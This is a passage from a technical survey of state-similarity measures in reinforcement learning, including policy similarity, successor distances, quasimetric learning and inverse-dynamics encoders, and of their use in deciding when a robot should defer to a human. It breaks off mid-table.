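In a variant of the game, the agent has to jump over red obstacles but strike green ones. An agent trained with RandConv learned to ignore colour and solved only 6.2% of the unseen red tasks, while one trained with the policy similarity embedding and no augmentation solved 37.9%. This is the paper's most encouraging result for an agent that has to notice hazards, because the embedding's encoder kept a small visual detail that changes the right action.

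### Removing the bias in continuous control

In continuous control, the usual estimate of policy similarity draws the two next states independently. Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* that this gives a state a nonzero distance from itself, the same fault MICo has.

Entangled bisimulation compares two states using the same random noise for both. Most continuous policies choose an action by computing a mean and a spread, then adding random noise scaled by the spread to the mean. Learned models of the next state work the same way. If the two states are identical, the shared noise gives them the same action and next state, so every sample gives a distance of exactly zero.

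Suppose the next positions from two states follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.1 apart. The Wasserstein distance between them is 0.1. Independent draws from the two distributions differ by about 1.13 on average, but so do two independent draws from the same distribution, so the real difference is lost. If the draws share the same noise, they differ by 0.1 for the two states and by 0 for a state compared with itself.

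The estimate is exact if the coordinates of the next state vary independently and the distance is a sum of suitable per-coordinate differences. Otherwise it can be too large, though it is still zero for equivalent states. Because the method samples from the agent's current policy and a learned model, old actions in the replay buffer don't distort the estimate. But the estimate is unbiased only with respect to that model, so errors in the model lead to errors in the distances.

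Bertran and colleagues ran six simulated control tasks with video backgrounds and a moving camera. Correcting the policy-based distance changed scores little. The score rose from 563 to 683 on a ball-catching task but fell from 379 to 364 on a walking task, and most differences were within the spread of five runs. Correcting the reward-based method DBC raised the scores on these two tasks from 132 to 735 and from 150 to 472. One likely reason is that the policy-based version compares average actions, which the policy network outputs directly, while DBC compares single sampled rewards. After the correction, the two kinds of distance performed similarly overall, so the large advantage of actions over rewards in the jumping task may not hold in other tasks.

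### Who knows the right action in a new state?

The metric requires the optimal action in the unfamiliar state, which a robot doesn't know when it is deciding whether to ask. Agarwal and colleagues concede that copying from the nearest state is impractical for this reason.

The robot's own policy is the obvious substitute for the optimal one, but it can hide the difference between states that look alike. If M looks just like K, the policy outputs "forward" in both, and the estimated distance is 0 instead of 1. The robot then judges M completely familiar, although its usual action is wrong there. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the error in the distance is at most the sum of two terms, one for each state, which measure how far the learned policy departs from the optimal one from that state onward. In M that departure is at least 1, so the bound allows an error as large as the true distance.

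Their experiment with imperfect policies tested only errors that were equally common in all states. They computed the metric from policies that took the wrong action up to 40% of the time, but the agent still imitated optimal actions, and it solved nearly as many tasks. At a 40% error rate, the immediate distance between states with opposite best actions shrinks from 1 to 0.2, but the same states still match. A policy that is right in familiar states and wrong in new ones does change which states match. The narrow layout is closer to that situation, and even the best method there solved mainly tasks that resembled the training ones.

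Demonstrations supply correct actions without a reward function. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *CLASS*, compared the next 16 actions a human demonstrator took from each pair of states, allowing for differences in speed, and trained an encoder to place states with the most similar actions close together. The robot then retrieved the 64 nearest demonstrated states and averaged their actions to choose its own. It succeeded 83% of the time on average across ten simulated test conditions, half with moving cameras or changing colours. The best other encoder, which learned from how close frames were in time, averaged 29%. Performance fell sharply when the camera was outside the region used in the demonstrations. The encoder must still infer which actions would follow from a new state.

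A single image may not determine the right action either. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-Remember*, describe a robot that has to move a cube "in the same manner as before" after watching a video of someone either lifting or pushing it. The robot then sees the same image in both cases but needs a different action in each. Any distance between single images is zero here, so the comparison has to include the relevant history.

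Demonstrations can at least help in choosing an encoder. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores encoders by whether states with similar vectors lead to similar expert actions. For each demonstrated state, it finds the ten nearest neighbours in the encoder's vectors and compares the next 50 expert actions. A score of 0 means the neighbours' actions are no more alike than those of random states from the same task, and 1 means they are identical. DINOv2, a widely used general image encoder, scored 0.51, and VGGT, an encoder built for 3D geometry, scored 0.41.

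They then trained a robot policy to imitate the vectors of 14 encoders. The encoder's score correlated strongly with the policy's success under new textures, lighting and clutter ($r = 0.87$), while its accuracy at recognising objects did not ($r = 0.17$). The highest and lowest success rates came from reference models added for comparison, not from the 11 ordinary encoders, which probably strengthens the correlation. Because the score uses only demonstrated states, an encoder can score well and still misplace a state unlike any of those demonstrated.

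### Asking a person for the action

A human at the scene can supply the missing action. In Han, Zeng and colleagues' *HIL-UMI* (2026), a person performs the task with a handheld gripper while the robot's policy, without moving any robot, proposes ten action sequences for the same camera images. With $H$ for the person's actions, $A_n$ for the proposals and $\rho$ for the distance between two sequences, the disagreement is

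$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \rho(A_n, H) - \frac{1}{2N(N-1)}\sum_{n \neq m} \rho(A_n, A_m)$$

The second term allows for tasks with several correct actions. Suppose the gripper can go around a cup on the left or the right, two units apart, and the person goes left. If five proposals go left and five go right, their average distance from the person is 1. Ten proposals that run straight into the cup also average 1. Subtracting half the average distance between proposals lowers the first score to 0.44 and leaves the second at 1.

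A high score marks a gap in the policy's training, and the person records a new demonstration from there. *SteerUMI* (2026) uses a similar score but checks it at each step to find where the disagreement begins. Neither method can determine when to call for help, because a person has to act before the robot can compute the score.

*Adapting by Analogy* (2025) checks for novelty before comparing actions. The robot flags an image as unfamiliar when its encoding is not similar enough to those of stored images. It then asks an expert which parts of the scene play the same role as parts of known situations, and reuses the behaviour from the best matches. The expert supplies the comparison of actions, but with a poor encoder the robot may fail to flag an unfamiliar image and so never ask.

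*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) predicts failures without human involvement. It combines the novelty of the encoded observation with the policy's uncertainty about its next actions. The uncertainty signal can flag a state that looks familiar but where the policy's next action is uncertain. If M looks like K and the policy moves forward with low uncertainty, both signals stay low.

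### Familiar actions, unfamiliar consequences

Action similarity is the right way to judge familiarity when the only question is which move to make. A mentor who could only advise the robot would say "forward" in A, B, C, D and E. A distance of zero between these states is correct for this purpose, because a robot that reliably follows its policy gains nothing by asking in any of them.

Judging familiarity by actions is wrong when the robot is deciding whether to act at all. With deferral worth 0.6, the robot should still hand the parcel over in B. The designer can fix this by counting "hand over" as an action. The best action in B then differs from the one in K, and the distance rises to 1.

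That repair doesn't help with D, where a robot that never errs should still go ahead. If the real robot sidesteps by accident 5% of the time, the expected loss is 0.045 in K and 0.095 in D. Supervision that prevents the slip but adds a loss of 0.07 is therefore worthwhile only in D. Adding a reward difference to the policy difference, as the exploration method EME does, would separate B from K but not D from K, because the optimal policy never incurs D's penalty. To distinguish D from K, the robot needs an estimate of the loss a mistake would cause.

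Human actions can also reveal a consequence that the reward leaves out. A demonstrator who cares about the vase would stop or go round it in C, so a distance built from those actions would separate C from K. This works only if someone has demonstrated what to do near a vase.

Lee and colleagues' robot had no such demonstration to follow. It had to pick up a mug and hang it on a rack, but sometimes it missed the mug and still moved to the rack with its gripper closed, performing a familiar sequence of actions that could no longer achieve anything. Han and colleagues train a separate model to estimate how far a task has advanced between two camera images taken a fixed time apart. They use it to select and label training data, but a similar check during operation might detect this failure, since it could register that the task was not advancing even though the arm was moving as usual.

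## Can familiarity be judged by how many steps away a state is?

All the distances so far need rewards or correct actions. An agent that has neither can still record which states follow which, and a temporal distance uses these records to estimate how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. Two views that look very different then count as close if one turn of the camera separates them.

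### Within k steps or not

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, trained a classifier to predict whether two images from an agent's recordings were close together in time. Positive training pairs were at most $k$ steps apart, with $k = 5$ in the main maze experiments, and negative pairs were much further apart. During an episode, the agent uses the classifier to compare its current image with up to 200 stored ones. If the classifier labels too few of them as within reach, the agent earns a bonus and stores the new image.

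This helps with the television problem, because changing the channel leaves the agent one step from where it was. ICM, which rewards an agent for failing to predict what it will see next, had a similar weakness in these mazes, where its agent learned to fire its gun until the ammunition ran out because each shot changed the picture unpredictably. With no task reward, Savinov and colleagues' agent scored 475 on a measure of the area covered, against 72 for ICM and 191 for an agent with no bonus.

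The score is still a poor distance because it can break the triangle inequality. In a chain of ten hops, each of four steps, the classifier gives each hop a probability near 1 and the two ends, 40 steps apart, a probability near 0. If distance is one minus the probability, the ten hop distances are each near 0 and add up to less than the distance between the ends. The score is also near 0 at both 40 steps and 400, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

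The classifier also makes mistakes. It was right on about 93% of held-out pairs. If it misclassifies 7% of unreachable pairs, about 14 of 200 stored images will wrongly seem within reach, and a rule that used only the best match would call almost everything familiar. Savinov and colleagues therefore use the 90th percentile of the scores, so a state counts as familiar only if roughly 20 stored images seem close. This works for exploration, where the agent stores many images from each area, but a robot that asks for help would keep asking about a place its mentor had approved only once.

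The classifier also transfers badly between dissimilar places. When it was trained on a single room with fixed wall textures and then used in the changing mazes, coverage fell to 43, far below that of the agent with no bonus.

### The successor distance

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define a graded alternative. Start the agent in $x$ and stop it at a random time, with probability $1-\gamma$ of stopping at each step. The chance of finding it in $y$ is

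$$p^\pi_\gamma(y \mid x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr\nolimits^\pi(s_k = y \mid s_0 = x)$$

A low chance suggests that $y$ is far away, but it may only mean that the agent never stays long in $y$. The successor distance corrects for this by comparing the chance with that of an agent that starts in $y$:

$$d^\pi(x,y) = \log \frac{p^\pi_\gamma(y \mid y)}{p^\pi_\gamma(y \mid x)}$$

Let $H$ be the number of steps before the agent first reaches $y$ from $x$. Until then it cannot be in $y$, and afterwards it behaves like an agent that started there $H$ steps late. So $p^\pi_\gamma(y \mid x)$ equals $p^\pi_\gamma(y \mid y)$ times the average of $\gamma^H$, which gives

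$$d^\pi(x,y) = -\log \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H}\big]$$

If the trip always takes $H$ steps, the distance is $H\log(1/\gamma)$. Dividing any successor distance by $\log(1/\gamma)$ therefore converts it into equivalent steps.

The triangle inequality follows from the same formula. The first arrival at $z$ from $x$ comes no later than the first arrival at $z$ after visiting $y$. The time taken from $y$ to $z$ is independent of the time taken to reach $y$, so the average of $\gamma^H$ for the whole trip is at least the product of the averages for the two legs. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives $d^\pi(x,z) \le d^\pi(x,y) + d^\pi(y,z)$. The distance need not be the same in both directions, so it is a quasimetric.

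The successor distance can also be finite when a trip may fail. Suppose a lift takes a robot upstairs in one step 99% of the time and otherwise jams permanently. The expected number of steps is infinite, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the successor distance is two equivalent steps, one for the ride and one for the 1% chance of jamming. A 50% chance of never arriving would add about 69 equivalent steps. If the agent can never get from $x$ to $y$, the distance is infinite.

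### Learning the distance from recordings

The agent learns the distance by contrast. It draws a state $x_i$ from its recordings and a state $y_i$ that came later on the same path, after a random delay with the same stopping rule as above. It does this for a whole batch and trains a function $f$ to match each start with its own later state:

$$-\sum_i \log \frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x_i,y_j)}}$$

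A second term does the reverse, matching each later state with its own start. With enough data, the best $f(x,y)$ is the logarithm of $p^\pi_\gamma(y \mid x)/p(y)$ plus a constant, where $p(y)$ is how often $y$ occurs as a later state overall. Subtracting $f(x,y)$ from $f(y,y)$ cancels $p(y)$ and the constant, leaving the successor distance.

In practice, Myers and colleagues write $f(x,y) = c(y) - d(x,y)$, train $c$ and $d$ together, and then discard $c$. The network for $d$ satisfies the triangle inequality by design. It adds an ordinary distance between two vectors to a one-way term, which is the largest amount by which any coordinate of the first vector exceeds the same coordinate of the second.

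Building the inequality into the network lets it join routes that were recorded separately. In one test, the recordings covered four kinds of one-way route across a flat space, and an agent had to travel between random places, including places that never appeared on the same route. The agent reached about 80% of its goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method.

### Temporal distance as an exploration bonus

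Jiang and colleagues built their exploration method, ETD, on this distance. The bonus at step $t$ is the distance from the nearest state earlier in the episode:

$$b_t = \min_{k<t} d(s_k, s_t)$$

ETD stores every state, so the bonus cannot exceed the distance from the previous state to the current one. If the policy had probability $p$ of making that step, this distance is at most $\log(1/(\gamma p))$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 0.70 for a step the policy takes half the time and 3.0 for one it takes 5% of the time. So the bonus rewards unusual steps as well as distance from everything seen so far.

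Jiang and colleagues recorded 100 random walks of 50 steps in a spiral maze on a 17 by 17 grid. They trained three distance measures on those 5,000 steps and used each to map every cell's distance from one chosen cell. The classifier of Savinov and colleagues got the immediate surroundings right but gave most of the maze the same score. Euclidean distance between features trained to predict the agent's actions was patchy. The successor distance grew steadily along the spiral, much like the true distance. The maps were compared by eye, and the agent can always turn round in this maze.

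They then tested ETD on eight tasks in MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds with a new layout in every episode. In the hardest, ObstructedMaze-Full, the agent has to find a key hidden in a box, move a ball that blocks a door, unlock the door and reach the goal. ETD came close to the best possible score within 20 million steps, with about twice the sample efficiency of NovelD, the strongest competing method. When they kept ETD's bonus but replaced its distance with other learned ones, the results barely changed on a simple key-and-door task but got worse on a harder maze.

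ETD still worked well with the added image noise that made NovelD fail, and it beat two other similarity-based methods, which also kept working. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) suggest that fresh noise at every step doesn't help match a state with its own future, so training doesn't push the network to encode it. This explanation doesn't extend to changes that persist. For example, a clock on the wall is an excellent clue to which image came later, so a network trained this way may well encode it.

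Mohamed and colleagues' own method, C-TeC, uses the same kind of training but drops the memory and the triangle inequality. It rewards the agent for actions that the network has difficulty matching to their later consequences. With no task reward, C-TeC explored about as well as ETD with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, better with a humanoid robot and in the survival game Crafter, and worse with an arm that moves a cube between bins. A good exploration bonus apparently doesn't need a true distance. But C-TeC has no reference set, so a deferring robot could not use its score to check whether a state resembles one that somebody has vouched for.

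*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) applies the successor distance to teams. Because the joint state space is too large, the method estimates a separate distance for each agent. This needs less data, but it can miss new combinations of familiar states, such as two robots that are each in a familiar place but are about to collide in a doorway for the first time.

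### Whose travel time?

The 2024 definition by Myers and colleagues takes the minimum over all policies, so it gives the distance for the agent best at reaching the target state. Contrastive training instead estimates the distance for the policy that collected the data, which can be much larger. For example, an agent that walks straight from the closed end of a corridor to a door ten steps away needs ten steps. An agent that steps forwards or backwards at random, turning round at the wall, needs 100 on average, and its successor distance is equivalent to 78 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

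A robot that learned its distances from such wandering would judge most places to be too far away and ask for help too often. Learning from recordings of an expert causes the opposite error. If a skilled driver can reverse out of a narrow passage in five steps and the robot cannot, a learned distance of five makes the passage seem safer than it is for the robot.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, aim for the shortest travel cost directly. Their method trains a quasimetric network to push all pairs of states as far apart as possible, provided that no recorded step gets longer than its true cost:

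$$\max_d\; \mathbb{E}\big[d(s,g)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,s') \le \text{cost of the step, for every recorded step } s \to s'$$

They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop moving when the shortest chain is taut. Similarly, the triangle inequality keeps $d(s,g)$ from exceeding the length of any recorded route, and pushing the states apart raises $d(s,g)$ to the length of the shortest one.

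Wang and colleagues tested the method on a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, using recordings of random driving. A score of 100 equals the result of planning with the true dynamics.

| Method | Average score for reaching nine different states |
|---|---|
| Quasimetric learning | 85.6 |
| The same objective with a symmetric distance | 73.3 |
| Contrastive learning | 53.8 |
| Contrastive learning with a quasimetric network | 72.3 |
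| Planning with the recorded steps only | 75.9 |

The contrastive estimates mostly resembled the random driver's travel times. Direction also mattered, because a car rolls downhill more easily than it climbs. In ETD's experiments, a symmetric distance did almost as well as a directional one. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to most moves in those environments being reversible. Their benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about how a distance handles irreversible steps.

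The price of quasimetric learning is that it assumes each action has one certain outcome. Take a robot on an icy ramp that gets to the top on one attempt in 100 and otherwise stays where it is. A single recorded success puts the top one step away. The successor distance, which allows for repeated attempts, makes it about 70 equivalent steps. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, handle chance and still aim for the best policy. They start from the contrastive estimate and add two conditions. Choosing an action takes no time, and the distance after taking action $a$ has to agree with the distances from the states it may lead to:

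$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s,a)}\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big]$$

They prove that repeatedly enforcing these conditions and the triangle inequality leads to the optimal distance if the recordings cover every state and action.

Nobody has such recordings for a building, so some shortcuts remain unseen. In the humanoid maze, the C-TeC agent learned to escape by jumping over a wall, which none of the rival methods discovered. Distances estimated from recordings made before the first jump would have put the two sides of that wall far apart. For a deferring robot, this kind of error is fairly harmless because it leads to unnecessary questions. An imagined shortcut is worse, because the robot may then fail to ask when it should. The quasimetric agent in the table did better than a planner restricted to recorded steps, so its network must have inferred useful links that nobody had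 recorded. Wang and colleagues suggest that an exploring agent should test any two states that the network places close together without a recorded short path between them. A deferring robot should treat such a pair as a reason to ask.

### Which way should a deferral rule measure?

Suppose a robot has explored a plateau up to the edge of a cliff. One step over the edge takes it to the bottom, and there is no way back up.

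| New state | Steps from the nearest known state | Steps back to a known state |
|---|---|---|
| The next patch of plateau | 1 | 1 |
| The bottom of the cliff | 1 | No way back |
| A ledge where a person has put the robot, too high for it to climb onto | No way there | 1 |
| A truck lane that crosses the plateau | 1 | 1 |

The bottom of the cliff is as familiar as the next patch of ground if distance is measured from memory to the new state, but infinitely far away if it is measured back to memory, because the agent cannot climb back up. ETD measures from memory to the new state. The output of Savinov and colleagues' classifier does not depend on direction, because they labelled each training pair by the number of steps between the images, regardless of which came first. The edge and the bottom are one step apart, so they form a positive example and the fall counts as familiar.

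The values of the states show which direction a deferral rule needs. Let $m$ be a known state and $d^*$ the successor distance for the best travelling policy, and suppose that rewards are never negative. From a new state $s$, the robot could go back to $m$ and then act as well as possible. The trip discounts what follows by $\gamma^H$, which averages $e^{-d^*(s,m)}$. The same argument applies to a trip from $m$ to $s$, so

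$$e^{-d^*(s,m)}\, V^*(m) \;\le\; V^*(s) \;\le\; e^{\,d^*(m,s)}\, V^*(m)$$

The distance from a new state back to memory limits how bad that state can be, and the distance from memory to the new state limits how good it can be. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an edge worth 0.9, the bottom of the cliff could be worth anything from 0 to 1. An explorer looking for something better has reason to use the distance from memory. If it were rewarded for the distance back instead, it would get its largest bonus by jumping off the cliff. Deferral depends on how bad the new state could be, so it needs the distance back.

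If deferring has value $h$, the robot may go ahead when $d^*(s,m) \le \log(V^*(m)/h)$ for some known state $m$. For a known state with value 0.9, with $h = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot may go ahead if it can return to that state within three steps. If each step can carry a penalty of up to $c$, the lower bound on $V^*(s)$ drops by $c\,(1-e^{-d^*(s,m)})/(1-\gamma)$. A penalty of 0.1 per step reduces the limit from three steps to one.

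The robot has to apply the rule before it takes a step, because asking for help at the bottom of the cliff would be correct but too late. The successor distance is also defined for a state combined with an action, so at the edge the robot can compare the way back after stepping forward, which doesn't exist, with the way back after stepping sideways. The floor also assumes that the robot will turn back. It supports trying something and retreating if it goes badly, but gives no guarantee if the robot keeps going.

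A simpler check looks only at the order of events. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes Grinsztajn's precedence estimation, which takes the recorded paths that contain both of two states and measures the share in which one comes after the other. A share near 1 suggests that the step between them is irreversible, and a share near one half suggests that the agent can go both ways. The bottom of the cliff always comes after the edge, so its share is 1. But a robot that has only driven down a corridor in one direction also gets a share of 1 there, although it could turn round at any time.

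*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) connects learned irreversibility with safe exploration, which aims to avoid states that permanently end the agent's run or do lasting damage. A bisimulation distance can miss a broken vase, but the number of steps back to the unbroken state is infinite, as long as the encoder represents the vase. Relative reachability, a penalty for side effects, rests on a similar idea. But harmless changes can also be irreversible. If the encoder also represents a wall clock, the agent can never return to any earlier state, so the measure treats every passing minute as irreversible harm. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of a state the agent must be able to restore.

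### Close in time, different in danger

The truck lane is one step from the plateau in both directions, but the robot should not stop there. A temporal distance measures whether the robot can reach one state from another and how soon. What happens to the robot on the way affects the distance only if it prevents the robot from arriving.

Suppose a truck destroys the robot on 1% of crossings. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this lengthens the way back by the equivalent of one step, as a slightly wider lane would. That is correct if destruction only means that the robot earns nothing more. If the owner counts it as a loss of 100, each crossing carries an expected loss of 1, but the distance does not change. So a short way back can justify going ahead only when nothing terrible can happen before the robot gets back.

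Even the extra step requires recordings of accidents. A robot with a 1% risk of an accident per crossing has about a 5% chance of completing 300 crossings unharmed. If it did, its recordings would lead it to learn the same distance as for a lane with no trucks.

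## What is lost when only controllable features count?

An encoder that leaves out everything the agent cannot influence would drop flickering screens, passing clouds and the wall clock that ruins a temporal distance, but it could also drop the trucks.

### Predicting the action

Inverse dynamics is a common way to train such an encoder. A network receives the encoded observations from before and after a step and has to predict which action the agent took. Training adjusts the encoder $\phi$ and this network together to minimise

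$$-\log p\big(a_t \mid \phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+1})\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$. If the robot is a metre further on in the second image, the action was probably "forward", so the encoder needs to represent position. The clock's hands move by the same amount whatever the robot does. They don't help with the prediction, so the encoder has no incentive to keep them.

The encoder may still keep them, because passing on the whole image unchanged would predict actions just as well. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) therefore restricts the encoder to a limited set of outputs, which forces it to leave something out. Without a constraint like this, the clock may remain in the vectors and cause false alarms.

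### From curiosity to a novelty score

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues used inverse dynamics to stop their curious agent, ICM, from seeking out things it cannot influence. ICM's bonus is a prediction error, so it involves no stored states. Inverse dynamics does not filter out randomness that the agent itself triggers, so ICM could still waste ammunition in the mazes used by Savinov and colleagues.

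Never Give Up, an agent that Badia and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the same kind of encoder for a true novelty score, with the vectors from the current episode as its reference set. E3B, from 2022, keeps the encoder but changes the measure. Henaff and colleagues give its bonus as

$$b(x_t) = \phi(x_t)^{\top}\Big[\sum_{i<t}\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top} + \lambda I\Big]^{-1}\phi(x_t)$$

where the sum runs over the current episode and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The matrix in brackets records how strongly earlier vectors already extend in each direction. Its inverse shrinks differences in directions where the vectors vary a lot and magnifies differences in directions where they hardly vary.

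Suppose the episode so far has produced the vectors (−20, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 0), (10, 0) and (20, 0), and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

| New vector | Distance to the nearest stored vector | E3B bonus |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), more of the usual variation | 5 | 0.025 |
| (0, 1), a small change of a new kind | 1 | 10 |

The two measures rank the new vectors in opposite orders. Henaff and colleagues tried Never Give Up's score, combined with NovelD's whole-history bonus, on 16 tasks from the dungeon game MiniHack. The combination did better than no bonus but considerably worse than the versions that used E3B. They suggest that a single large-scale feature can dominate a Euclidean distance, as in the table, but they did not test this explanation. The spiral-maze test, where Euclidean distances between such vectors were patchy, gives it some support. Inverse dynamics requires only that the action can be decoded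 from two vectors, not that distant states have distant vectors.

E3B has its own weakness as a trigger for deferral. It gives a vector of zeros a bonus of exactly 0, even if the agent has stored nothing, so a state whose vector is near zero would never lead to a request for help.

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) observe that E3B comes close to counting the agent's visits to each position in grid worlds. They test the bonus on a task where the agent must discover and remember an invisible path. The bonus raised the success rate of one agent with a suitable memory from 16% to 56%, but lowered that of an agent with no memory from 6% to almost zero. Visiting new positions is useful only if the agent can retain what it finds there, and the bonus does not measure whether it can.

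### What may an encoder safely ignore?

*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) defines a setting where the agent can ignore part of the world without doing any worse. Its exogenous block MDP divides the state into an endogenous part $s$, which the agent can influence, and an exogenous part $e$, which it cannot. "Block" means that each observation can come from only one state, so a perfect encoder could recover $s$ from the observation.

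The setting rests on two assumptions. The first is that the two parts evolve independently:

$$P(s', e' \mid s, e, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(e' \mid e)$$

This means that the agent's actions cannot change $e$, and $e$ cannot change what the actions do to $s$. The second assumption is that the reward depends on $s$ and the action but not on $e$. Luo and colleagues include both assumptions in the definition. Efroni and colleagues include only the first in their formal definition, and they switch to a different planning method if the reward depends on $e$.

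In one example, an agent walks past a pond. Its position on the path is $s$, and the ducks, ripples and sunlight are $e$. Under both assumptions, two states with the same $s$ have the same rewards and the same future, so the bisimulation distance between them is zero. Ignoring $e$ therefore removes false alarms without hiding any hazard.

Lamb and colleagues apply the word "exogenous" only to things that can never interact with the agent, such as cars beyond the barrier on a divided freeway. An obstacle that blocks a robot arm is endogenous even if the arm cannot move it, because it affects what the arm can do. An oncoming truck that could hit the agent is also endogenous, so an encoder should represent it, but the training objective may not ensure that it does.

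### When one step is not enough

Inverse dynamics can also lose features that the agent does control. Lamb and colleagues give the example of six places in a ring, where each action moves the agent one place clockwise or anticlockwise. If the encoder merges each place with the one opposite, the network can still predict every action perfectly, because the two actions always lead to different merged places. A robot that had visited places 1, 2 and 3 would then measure each of places 4, 5 and 6 as being at distance zero from a place it already knew. Efroni and colleagues show that inverse dynamics can merge any two states that the agent never reaches from a common previous state.

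Multi-step inverse models look further ahead. AC-State, Lamb and colleagues' method, predicts the first action from the current observation and one that came $k$ steps later:

$$-\log p\big(a_t \mid \phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+k});\, k\big), \qquad k \text{ drawn from } 1, \dots, K$$

If the robot on the ring also has a "wait" action and starts at place 2, finding it at place 4 two steps later means that it moved clockwise first. Finding it at place 1 means that it first moved anticlockwise or waited. An encoder that merged places 1 and 4 could not distinguish these cases, so separating the two places now lowers the loss.

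Efroni and colleagues' earlier method, PPE, starts each episode in nearly the same state and predicts the full sequence of actions that led to an observation. They tested it in a grid world with coloured ellipses drifting across the image. With 200,000 episodes for each time step, PPE no longer merged any pair of action sequences that led to different states. With 500,000, it still wrongly separated 56 pairs that led to the same state. Such separations can cause false alarms in a novelty score, and wrong mergers can cause it to miss hazards.

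In a combination-lock task, the agent had to choose the correct action out of ten up to 40 times in a row. PPE solved the task at every length tested. A one-step inverse method and a bisimulation method did not solve it at any length within 500,000 episodes. Until the agent finds a reward, a bisimulation distance gives it no basis for telling any states apart.

More steps do not always fix the problem. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives two counterexamples. In one of them, adapted here to a delivery round, a robot leaves its depot on one of two one-way loops and can neither wait nor turn round. The long loop has two stops and the short loop has one. The robot can travel between any two places in three steps, so by Lamb and colleagues' proof $K = 3$ should be sufficient. But a model with $K = 3$ can merge the short loop's stop with the long loop's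 second stop. Starting from the depot, the robot can be at the short loop's stop after one step or three, and at the other only after two, so the network can identify the stop from $k$ alone. After four steps the robot can be at either stop, depending on which loop it took first, so the model has to distinguish them.

If $D$ steps are enough to travel between any two places, the model may need to look ahead on the order of $D^2$ steps. Levine and colleagues prove that $2D^2 + D$ steps are always enough to separate two states if any lookahead can separate them. For $D = 10$, that is 210 steps.

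If both loops have two stops, no amount of lookahead forces the encoder to separate the stops on a loop. Either stop on the left loop shows only that the robot turned left, so the encoder can merge the two. Levine and colleagues' fix, ACDF, adds forward prediction, which requires the current vector and action to determine the next vector. If the two stops share a vector, the robot's next location sometimes has that same vector and sometimes is the depot. The next vector is then unpredictable, so the encoder has to separate the stops.

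Levine and colleagues trained both methods on an image-based maze with periodic movement of this kind. AC-State produced an encoder good enough for planning in 1 of 20 runs, compared with 19 of 20 for ACDF. They call the failures edge cases, because a single place where the robot can stand still should make $K = D$ sufficient. Most ground robots can meet that condition, but a fixed-wing drone can't because it has to keep moving to stay in the air.

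### What trained encoders keep and drop

Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved at random between nine positions for six hours. A television, flashing lights and bobbing toy birds surrounded the arm, and people moved in the background. The researchers then measured how accurately another network could predict the arm's position from each encoder's output.

| Encoder | Accuracy in identifying the arm's position |
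|---|---|
| Autoencoder (trained to reconstruct the image) | 20.8% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1% |
| One-step inverse dynamics | 86.8% |
| AC-State | 99.8% |

The one-step encoder merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts. When Lamb and colleagues reconstructed images from AC-State's output, the arm was in the right place and the television and lights were blank. The objective does not distinguish a person in the background from a television. If the recordings never show a person affecting the arm, nothing in training leads the encoder to represent a person who is about to step within the arm's reach.

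In a second test, nine agents moved in nine separate mazes that appeared in the same image. AC-State recovered all 68 positions of the controlled agent and ignored the other eight agents, although they looked and moved just like it.

In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained an encoder on images of moving dots, using one-step inverse dynamics and forward prediction. The encoder's output vectors had 64 dimensions. With one controlled dot, almost all the variation was in two dimensions, matching the dot's two coordinates. Adding a second dot under separate control raised the number to four. When the second dot moved randomly instead, the number stayed at two, so the encoder had dropped that dot. Ivashkov and colleagues note that the theory of multi-step models does not cover their setting, which has continuous states and actions.

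The results on false alarms are encouraging, but they provide no evidence about missed hazards, because the random dot, the other agents and the television could not affect the controlled agent.

### A load that falls by itself

Suppose a robot crosses a loading bay under a crane. At each step of its training recordings it either goes forward one metre or waits, with equal probability. The crane drops a load that covers the whole bay, at a time that does not depend on the robot. Consider three possible loads:

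- Sand stops the wheels, so the robot stays where it is from then on.
- Water ruins the parcel but doesn't affect the wheels.
- Steel beams destroy the robot and end the recording.

Water breaks only the second assumption, because it changes the reward but not the robot's movement. Sand and steel also break the first, because they change what "go" does.

A one-step inverse model can predict the robot's action without information about a load of sand that is still in the air. If the robot has moved a metre, the action was "go", and otherwise it was "wait". Once the sand has landed and trapped the robot, a robot that hasn't moved may have tried either action, so information about the sand improves the prediction. Training therefore encourages the encoder to represent the sand only after the robot is stuck.

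A multi-step model can do better. Suppose the robot is one metre further on after three steps. The probability that its first action was "go" depends on when the sand lands:

| When the sand lands | Probability that the first action was "go" |
|---|---|
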